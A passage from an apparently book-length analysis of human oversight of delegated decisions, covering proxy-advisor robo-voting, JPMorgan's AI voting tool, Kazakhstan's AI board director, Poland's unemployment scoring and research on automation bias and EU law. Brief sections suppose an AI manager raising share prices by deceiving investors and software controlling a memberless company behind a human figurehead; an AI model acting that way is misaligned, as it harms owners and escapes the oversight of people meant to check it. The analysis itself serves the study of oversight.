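The Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* makes robo-voting look more important. It counted 114 institutional investors, together managing more than $5 trillion, that voted in lockstep with one of the two advisers in 2020. Both results can be right, because an investor's total assets include bonds and foreign shares, which carry no vote at American companies. Matsusaka and Shu also left out pension funds, which they suspect robo-vote a great deal, and funds that study a few contested items and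 leave the rest to the adviser.

At a hearing in 2018, the head of ISS defended the industry by saying that 87% of the shares it voted for clients followed the clients' own custom policies. This is consistent with Matsusaka and Shu's figures, since big managers hold most of the shares and can afford their own policies. But a custom policy is a set of rules written in advance, which the adviser applies to each company. A client may have thought hard about the rules without ever looking at the company, much as Cigna's officials decided on refusals years before the claims arrived.

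It is also hard to tell whether investors follow proxy advisers or already agree with them. The consultancy Alliance Advisors points out that nearly everyone votes the same way on routine items, which raises any measure of alignment. It found that big investors who subscribed only to ISS often agreed with Glass Lewis too. The advisers survey investors before setting their policies, so their advice may partly repeat what investors already think. Researchers can't observe a fund's preferences separately from its votes (Matsusaka and Shu, 2022).

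I would put most weight on robo-voters' small share of the votes, which means they seldom decide who sits on a board. But they do show how many managers with a formal duty to vote will stop considering how to vote once someone offers them an easy answer.

### JPMorgan replaces its advisers

In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset management business told its staff that it would stop using outside advisers for shareholder votes at American companies. An in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, took over their role. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a platform that manages the voting process, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the employees who choose a fund's investments. The business manages more than $4.5 trillion (ESG Today, *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal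 AI Platform*).

People at JPMorgan still have the right to decide each vote. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global Proxy Voting Guidelines* make a named employee in each location responsible for voting, together with the portfolio managers, research analysts and a specialist team. That team has more than 30 people in five cities. If its members divided 3,000 meetings equally, each would have about a hundred a year, mostly within a few months in spring. They could study the contested ones properly but would have to take many of the others on trust.

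The change may be smaller than it sounds. JPMorgan has replaced another company's recommendations with those of its own software, which it can inspect and alter, and the same employees can still reject them. A mistake in Proxy IQ will affect only JPMorgan's votes, whereas a mistake at ISS can affect thousands of clients. But companies and journalists often find out what ISS recommends and argue with it, which is harder to do with an internal tool.

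The 2026 voting season produced no upheaval. *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts* (Sugue, 2026) reports that support for directors standing for re-election at American companies reached a record 94.5%. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, although shareholders put fewer of them to a vote. These figures cover the whole market, so they can't show whether Proxy IQ gave good advice.

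Other investors have also moved away from the advisers, but not necessarily towards AI. Sugue reports that, among more than 60 investors, votes matched the standard recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis less often than before. Some managers are passing the choice of how to vote back to savers. Vanguard (2026) says that over half a million investors now pick a voting policy for their part of its funds, more than six times as many as before. That is still only about 1% of its more than 50 million customers. Those who take part choose a policy once and leave it in place, and the options have included policies written by proxy advisers.

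Fund managers may also stop voting. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes guidance in which the American securities regulator told firms running index funds that they could abstain, pass the decision on or use "mirror voting", which copies the proportions in which everyone else votes. This would give more power to the shareholders who still choose how to vote. If index funds own 25% of a company and mirror the rest, the other 75% of shares decide the outcome, so a founder with 38% of the shares would have 51% of the votes that count.

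AI could also make voting better informed. ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor?* describes research in which an AI's recommendation predicted shareholders' eventual support better than a favourable one from ISS. That doesn't show that the AI's recommendations were good advice, but if good analysis becomes almost free, even a small investor with only $5 to gain might find it worthwhile to cast an informed vote.

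### An AI with a seat on the board

In September 2025 Kazakhstan's government went further than JPMorgan, at least formally, when it appointed an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the state's stakes in oil, mining, power and railway companies. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and has access to the board's decisions going back to 2008. The fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). It had taken part in six meetings by the time of the fund's *Annual Report 2025*.

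SKAI has one vote on a board of eight. If everyone votes, it can change the result only by turning a four-to-three split among the seven people into a tie. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as the only shareholder, can remove any director. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana, a news agency covering Central Asia, that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never see them. The people who write the prompts may have more influence than SKAI's one vote suggests, because a director that appears impartial can be useful to them.

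Even SKAI's one vote may be invalid, because Kazakh law allows only a natural person to be a director, as *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) explains. The law also forbids directors to delegate their work, yet somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballot when the board votes by post. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a board decision. The financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot project.

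Another of the fund's plans could matter more. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, Samruk-Kazyna sets a target of making up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years, using assistants for finance, procurement, legal work and investment. Even without a vote, these assistants could influence what the fund's employees propose long before a proposal reaches the board.

Other boards have used AI too, usually without giving it a vote. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL would vote on investments, though Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company has an AI observer with no vote. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that its directors use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse questions before meetings. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, told Birchall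 he knows of boards that have given a bot a vote but that this is "very uncommon". Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, said some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. If so, an AI with no formal title has affected a board decision more than SKAI is ever likely to.

Directors who rely on AI remain responsible for the result. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison 2026) quotes a South African lawyer who warns that directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision may lose the legal protection that courts give to honest business judgements. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen 2026) argues for using AI because part-time directors depend on what executives choose to tell them, and AI can help them find what the executives left out. Used this way, AI gives directors back some of the control they are supposed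 to have.

### A company with nobody in it

*The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), by the American law professor Shawn Bayern, describes how software could run a company that has no human owner or director. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. As its only member, she signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program determines. She gives the company some property and then resigns. If the company survives her departure, the program in effect controls a legal person that can own things, sign contracts and sue.

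Many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks careful drafting could prevent this, such as by having two such companies own each other. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts were unlikely to read the statutes that way. Scherer is probably right about how a judge would react to a company designed to have nobody in it, but a judge would rule on it only if someone brought a case.

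Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that states have little reason to check who controls a company, because they earn fees by registering companies and compete for the business. If one state became strict, a program could use a company registered in another. LoPucki was particularly worried about crime, because a program can't go to prison and its creator may be impossible to find.

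A human figurehead would be much easier to arrange. The company would keep a member or director who signs whatever the software recommends, and anyone who looked the company up would see an ordinary business. A director who did this would neglect her duty to use her own judgement, but if the recommendations were usually good, nobody would have much reason to complain.

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the software's legal status. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons but has no such rule for LLC managers. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI from serving as a director or manager. Wyoming, in contrast, passed a law in 2021 allowing "algorithmically managed" companies, provided their code could be changed. None of these measures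 would stop a human figurehead from signing for the software. A register of the people who really control each company would help more, but in 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the one Congress had created.

### Why the owners did well anyway

Shareholders gave up control and mostly got rich. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton estimate that American shares have returned about 6.5% a year above inflation since 1900, a rate at which money grows more than twentyfold in fifty years. In *The Literature of Economics* (1983), George Stigler and Claire Friedland re-examined data from the 1930s and found no sign that companies controlled by their managers had earned less or paid their executives more than companies with a dominant owner.

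Giving up control also let people spread their savings. Hendrik Bessembinder calculated in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) that the best 4% of American companies accounted for the whole net gain of the stock market since 1926. An owner who ran a single company would probably have missed them, but a shareholder could own a small part of hundreds of companies by leaving managers to run them.

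This is strong evidence that people can do well without effective control. American shareholders were partly lucky, since the United States had an unusually good century, while investors in Russia and China lost everything in revolutions. They also had protections that worked even when they weren't watching the company.

Courts were one of these. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a Chicago company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that they had been grossly negligent, although the sale price was well above the market price, and the case settled for about $23.5 million. In 1986 Delaware let companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but directors can still be liable for disloyalty. A single shareholder can bring such a case on behalf of all shareholders,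 and the lawyers take their fee from the money recovered.

Companies also have to publish audited accounts. Congress extended this duty to more companies in 1964. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006) that shares in the companies most affected gained at least 11% relative to those of companies that already had to disclose.

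If managers still run a company badly, its share price falls and an outsider can buy it cheaply and replace them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) that when states made such takeovers harder, wages rose and productivity and profits fell. But the threat of a takeover deters only serious waste, because a bidder who has to pay 30% above the market price gains nothing unless the managers have wasted more than 23% of what the company could be worth.

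Tying managers' pay to the share price gives them a reason to care about it, though it has also tempted some to falsify their company's accounts. A shareholder who dislikes this arrangement can sell her shares, and the most she can lose is what she paid for them.

Most of these arrangements solve the problem of the $5 gain by making checking worthwhile for somebody. A lawyer with a share of the damages or a bidder who buys the whole company can gain enough to justify the work, unlike a small owner.

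### What would protect owners from an AI manager

A takeover bidder only needs to see that a company is worth less than it could be and that someone else would run it better. She doesn't need to understand how its manager thinks, so takeovers would protect fairly well against an AI that managed one company badly. They would work less well if every company used similar systems, because the bidder would have nothing better to install. They would not work at all against Bayern's memberless company, which has no shares to buy.

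Courts would have more trouble holding an AI accountable. McEnteggart says that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law", and the owners ultimately pay any fine on the company. Judges could hold the human directors or the software's developer liable instead, but giving them a reason to check the AI's decisions wouldn't make them able to do it. The Trans Union directors lost because they had plainly not informed themselves before deciding. An AI could produce excellent supporting analysis for any decision it recommended, and a court might find nothing wrong with the procedure.

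AI could improve disclosure in some ways, because a company could record every instruction its AI received and every action it took, which nobody can do with a chief executive. But no shareholder could read the whole record, so auditors would use AI too. If they used the same model as the company, or one with the same faults, they might miss the same errors. Shareholders would want auditors who used a different AI system and were rewarded for finding errors.

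Of these protections, I would trust pay the least. An AI doesn't need a salary, so the equivalent is to train or instruct it to raise the share price. Human managers with that incentive have sometimes raised the price by deceiving investors, and fear of prison kept many others from doing so. A more capable manager without that fear would be better at finding ways to raise the price that don't benefit the owners. Christiano saw this danger in giving AI measurable targets.

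The right to sell shares would still protect a saver who distrusted one company's AI. If she distrusted the AI in every company, she could move her money into land or government bonds, though other people with the same worry may already have driven up their prices. She could sell her shares only as long as someone was still willing to buy them.

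## Job-centre clerks who could overrule a score, and the law on human decisions

Between 2014 and 2019, a computer score largely determined what help an unemployed person in Poland could apply for, and he could not take his case to a competing job centre. The clerk who interviewed him could change the result but hardly ever did. We know a good deal about why, because researchers have since obtained the scoring rules and the ministry's statistics and have interviewed clerks.

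### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Polish job centres have answered to local governments since 2000, and the labour ministry could not order them to help one person rather than another. In 2011, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any training, subsidy or similar programme. About 90% of the registered unemployed belonged to some group with legal priority, so in practice the clerks chose who got a place. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how the ministry, which could not easily find more money, introduced scoring to regain some control over these choices.

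Each person's questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. The clerk asked the other 16 aloud and ticked the answers on a list that the ministry had advised clerks to keep out of the person's sight. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, with higher scores for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, one for how far the person was from finding work and one for how ready they were to take it. It then weighted the totals, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and proposed one of three profiles.

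The government later described the profiles in a memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The shares below come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people who could manage mostly by themselves | Job offers and, in justified cases, training or money to start a business | 2% |
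| II | People who needed intensive support | Almost everything the job centre offered | 65% |
| III | People furthest from work | A few special programmes, which many areas barely ran | 33% |

The profile greatly affected the help people received. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that traineeship referrals made up 9.9% of the help given to people in the second profile and 0.8% for those in the third. At one job centre, clerks met some people in the second profile every week and some in the third only twice a year. People who refused to be scored lost their registration for 120 days after the first refusal, along with the free health insurance that many had registered to get.

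The questions left out a lot. The one about what made it hard for the person to take a job had 22 possible answers, but none was homelessness or a criminal record. The possible answers to another, about what he was prepared to do to improve his chances, included moving abroad and working without a contract, although Polish law requires employers to provide a written one. A man who would commute three hours a day for good wages, but not for bad ones, had to be recorded as either willing or unwilling.

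### Why clerks changed so few results

The ministry told job-centre directors in 2015 that clerks had changed the proposed profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report this figure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, and add that 49.3% of clerks had changed a profile at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite a later estimate that clerks changed the profile in less than 4% of cases.

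One reason was that clerks had to type a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they accepted it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system for several years, writes in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that clerks mostly didn't have time to consider results in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

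The clerks were short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Some clerks probably didn't ask all the questions.

Clerks' trust in the score also partly explains their reluctance to overrule it, but it can't be the main explanation. Niklas found that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. But when the ministry surveyed 327 job centres in 2016, 44.6% said the profiles did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that even clerks critical of the system were reluctant to overrule it.

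Clerks also differed in how often they made changes. If each had scored 234 people, a rate of 0.58% would mean an average of 1.4 changes per clerk. If those changes had been spread at random, about three-quarters of clerks would have made at least one, but only half did. A minority must therefore have made most of the changes, which fits Niklas's finding that practice varied with the culture of the local office.

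Clerks also influenced results by choosing which answers to tick, but the official figure of 0.58% doesn't count these choices as changes. For a homeless man, one clerk ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were rejecting him for having no address, and a lack of skill in presenting himself if she thought the problem was hygiene. Some clerks made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The man could not see the ticked answers or appeal against the profile. The official figure therefore understates the clerks' effective control, but nobody could check how they used it.

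### Who set the profiles, and how the system ended

The officials who designed the formula had decided much of the outcome before the first interview and, as at Cigna, had more influence than the people who signed the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that the ministry had adjusted the formula until it put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Officials expected this to alter the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed, which they described as hundreds of thousands of people. The statute said that help should be appropriate to individual needs, but officials did no statistical analysis of whether the groups matched those needs.

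The public did not know this at the time. The ministry kept the formula secret, saying the unemployed would cheat if they knew it. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group, had studied the system using statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It went to court for the scoring rules and won in 2016. Some people did then use the published questions to get the profile they wanted. Flaszyńska writes that some aimed for the third profile so that the job centre would leave them alone while they kept their health insurance.

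Poland's ombudsman challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny). In its judgment of 6 June 2018, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, the Tribunal ruled that the law did not have to provide a separate appeal against a profile. But it struck down the provision that let the minister decide by regulation which personal data the system used, because the constitution requires such matters to be set by statute. It gave the government twelve months to respond.

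So the court ruled against the system on a point about data, not because the clerks' oversight was weak. In a separate document issued the same day, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), the judges pointed out that neither the statute nor the regulation settled whether the computer's result was binding or a clerk could correct it. Only the ministry's handbook and the software gave clerks this nominal authority, which the government later described to the Sejm as the right to make the final decision.

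Parliament abolished the profiles in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning them on 15 June. The questionnaire survived as an optional aid, and the formula behind its two scales did not change, but clerks no longer had to produce a score and could offer anyone any form of help, whatever the result. Ending the profiles had taken a campaign group, an ombudsman and two courts about five years, even though thousands of clerks had each been able to change a person's profile with a short written note.

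### What an override rate can and cannot reveal

The 0.58% alone does not prove that the clerks' oversight was empty, since people would also rarely overrule an excellent system. Suppose the score is wrong in a fraction *w* of cases. The clerk corrects a fraction *h* of the wrong scores and mistakenly changes a fraction *f* of the right ones. The override rate is then

*wh* + (1 − *w*)*f*

and very different clerks can produce the same rate.

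| Situation | Scores that are wrong (*w*) | Wrong scores corrected (*h*) | Right scores changed (*f*) | Override rate | People left with the wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good score, attentive clerk | 1% | 58% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.4% |
| Poor score, clerk who seldom looks | 20% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.58% | 19.4% |
| Poor score, clerk who changes results at random | 20% | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.58% | 20.3% |

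Telling these clerks apart requires knowing which scores were wrong. Nobody checked that in Poland, but the ministry's own adjustment allows a rough estimate. If the new target moved more than 10% of people to a different profile, either the old profile or the new one was wrong for each of them. At least one version of the formula must therefore have been wrong for at least 5% of the unemployed, about nine times the share of results that clerks changed. Some clerks may have quietly corrected errors by ticking different answers. Even so, this estimate and the five-minute interviews are better evidence of weak oversight than the override rate alone.

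A high rate of overruling proves just as little. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studies American judges who decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. It finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Telling all the judges to overrule more often would have made decisions worse overall.

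### Experiments on people who receive scores

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, these students responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time.

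Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested something closer to a public decision in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited 554 people online and asked each to read descriptions of 25 real defendants and predict whether they would fail to appear in court or be arrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen scored every prediction against what the defendants had gone on to do. The estimate made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell when it was right or how accurate they were themselves. The estimate also led them to raise their predictions of risk for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

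In a larger experiment with 2,140 people, published in 2021, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score can change how people weigh risk against other aims. Participants deciding on government loans for home repairs became more cautious when they saw a score, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A clerk who overrules some scores may therefore still make decisions that the scores have shifted in one direction.

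These participants were members of the public with a few minutes and little at stake, so trained officials might do better than these results suggest. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first with 605 people, the second with 904 and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In none of the experiments did the first group follow the prediction more often, as it should have if people were especially inclined to defer to machines.

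The comparison shows that people did not defer to algorithms more than to experts, but not whether they deferred to either by the right amount. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had become careful after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. This is a reasonable guess about one result. If it is right, officials' habits of checking can change quickly.

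### When the score was wrong and the staff noticed

The best evidence that people can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will later end up in care. For some time, the software miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so staff unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low.

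In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recomputed what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. This let them separate wrong scores from right ones, which the Polish figures don't allow. The staff did use the score, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even for high scores, where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

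In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of cases it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. With the staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. The staff were clearly doing more than approving the algorithm's scores, but the smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were better, because some of the children they decided not to investigate may have needed an investigation.

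*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they departed from a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past. This focus on extreme scores is sensible if they are the most informative, but it could also mean that staff check least where a mistake would matter most.

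The American staff had advantages over the Polish clerks. They could look up a family's history themselves, so they might see something on their screen that conflicted with a faulty score. They also had the caller's account of what had just happened, which the algorithm did not use. A Polish clerk had about five minutes and little information beyond the answers she had just typed in. *How Context Matters* (2025) notes that research on oversight has mostly studied the limits of human thinking. Its own study of the Polish job centres groups the causes under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This is encouraging, because a government can change caseloads and rules more easily than human psychology.

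### When the law treats a decision as human

European law has had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count as theirs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect twelve days before the Polish judgment, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law permits or to which the person has explicitly agreed. In most of these cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

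A law that covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems to let organisations avoid it by having a person approve each decision without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. In their view, human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The judges found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

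The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company explained only in general terms and said the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges worried that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank would make the decision but be unable to explain the score, while the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

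This makes a low override rate more useful as evidence than it first seemed. It reveals little about whether the reviewers are negligent, but it is good evidence that the score determines what happens, which was the deciding question in the SCHUFA case. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A Polish job centre whose clerks accepted more than 96% of profiles would have had trouble arguing that its decisions did not draw strongly on those profiles. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company sells to another, and judges would still have to decide whether it applies when the score and the clerk belong to the same public service.

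Strangely, it also means that the law treats a bank that trusts a score because the score is excellent the same as a bank that never checks. Both depend on the score equally. This is defensible because Article 22 mostly gives people a way to challenge a result and does not ban the score, and someone misjudged by an accurate system needs that protection as much as anyone.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of when companies and governments may use fully automated decisions. For contracts, a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The current text stays in force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a new one. Britain has already loosened its version, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts the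 data protection authorities' idea into statute.

### The EU's duty to provide human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the system before anyone uses it to make a decision. Companies that build "high-risk" AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

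High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits and services, rating people's credit and selecting job applicants. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's amendments, proposed in November 2025 and known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices and lifts. They did not change the oversight duty itself. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

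Even then, Article 14 might not cover a system like Poland's. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and the Polish formula added up points that officials had chosen. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur mention that other researchers mistook this simple set of rules for AI. Article 22 is the better protection here because it covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

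### Does a human reviewer make a bad system respectable?

Ben Green (2022) makes the strongest case against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms, including experiments he ran with Chen. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies also do harm, because an agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a clerk who had little control rather than on the officials who bought or designed the system.

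Poland fits this account well. The government described the profiles as clerks' decisions even in the memorandum that proposed abolishing them. The ministry had kept the formula secret for two years, and nobody outside the ministry could examine the proportions it had chosen.

The Allegheny study found staff catching errors in a real public service, which weakens Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms but not his practical proposal. Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that experiments support the oversight it plans. The public should then be able to review that justification, and elected bodies should approve or reject it. Allegheny might have passed such a test. The Polish ministry tested its questionnaire on almost 6,000 people at 24 job centres in 2013, but as far as the documents show, it used the pilot data to get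 the proportions it wanted, not to find out whether clerks could spot a wrong profile.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different reply, arguing that a person may be there for reasons besides correcting errors. The person can explain a decision to those it affects, treat them with respect, or slow the process down enough for someone to object. A clerk who never changed a profile could still have told a man what it meant. In Poland, clerks often failed to do even that. One man told researchers that the clerk had started asking questions without explaining why, and that he did not know which profile he had or what the profiles were. The paper's argument is still a good one, and it suggests that a law should specify what the human is there to do, so that somebody can check whether it is being done.

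Dropping the requirement, which Green does not propose, would also leave people with the same faulty algorithm and nobody to appeal to. His argument is strongest against governments that use reviewers instead of testing the system, and much weaker against those that do both.

### Testing whether a reviewer has any power

Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs power, information, enough self-control to use them, and intentions that suit the job. A Polish clerk who was exhausted or afraid of her supervisor might lack that self-control. A problem with her intentions is easier to overlook. Job centres earned bonuses for placing people in work, so a clerk had a reason to give the best help to those who least needed it, which one manager called "picking raisins".

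An agency could check the results directly by having experienced staff decide 500 randomly chosen cases again without seeing the score. If the score was wrong in a fifth of cases, they would find about 100 errors. A clerk like the one in the table who seldom looks would have corrected three of them, and an attentive clerk 58, so the agency would not have to rely on the override rate. But if the score was very accurate, the same sample would contain only about five errors, too few to judge anyone by. The agency would need a much larger sample, or it could plant errors, as some tests of software reviewers do.

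A job centre could also make accepting a score take as much work as rejecting it. In Poland, clerks had to explain their decision only when they rejected the computer's answer. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who use AI for serious decisions write a justification in their own words. If a job centre required this for every result, or for a random tenth of them, clerks would save no work by clicking "accept". The job centre could also have clerks record their own choice before they see the score. Both measures would take time that a clerk with 234 people does not have. An agency that says it cannot pay for that time is admitting that it cannot provide the oversight it has promised.

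All of these tests are harder to apply to AI that writes. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, compare older tools, which produce outputs such as a risk score, with language models that can summarise a witness statement or draft an assessment. Researchers can count how often a score is wrong, but a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true, and it usually comes with fluent reasons that make it more convincing. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using such models in their operations until there is adequate evidence about them. That may be too strict for routine paperwork, where a mistake does little harm, but they are right that the old measures don't work for these models. Polish clerks either kept a profile or changed it, whereas a clerk who rewrites two sentences of a drafted assessment and signs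 the rest has neither fully accepted the draft nor overruled it. Only someone who reads the original file can tell whether she changed the sentences that mattered.

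## Pilots and doctors who lose practice

When Poland abolished its profiles in 2019, job-centre clerks could go back to choosing what help to offer. They had kept interviewing unemployed people throughout, and many had made such choices before 2014. Someone who has stopped doing a task altogether may find it much harder to take back. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can always return to serious checking because her skill never fades, but pilots and doctors can lose their skills.

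### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in industrial plants. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the engineers could not automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. But the machine now does the routine work that kept them in practice.

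An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments. One who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and he can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own clumsiness. He is taking over because something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual when he probably has less. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that much time.

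Watching the machine is no easier, because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some managers made operators write down the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no operator can check its decisions as it makes them. Operators can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

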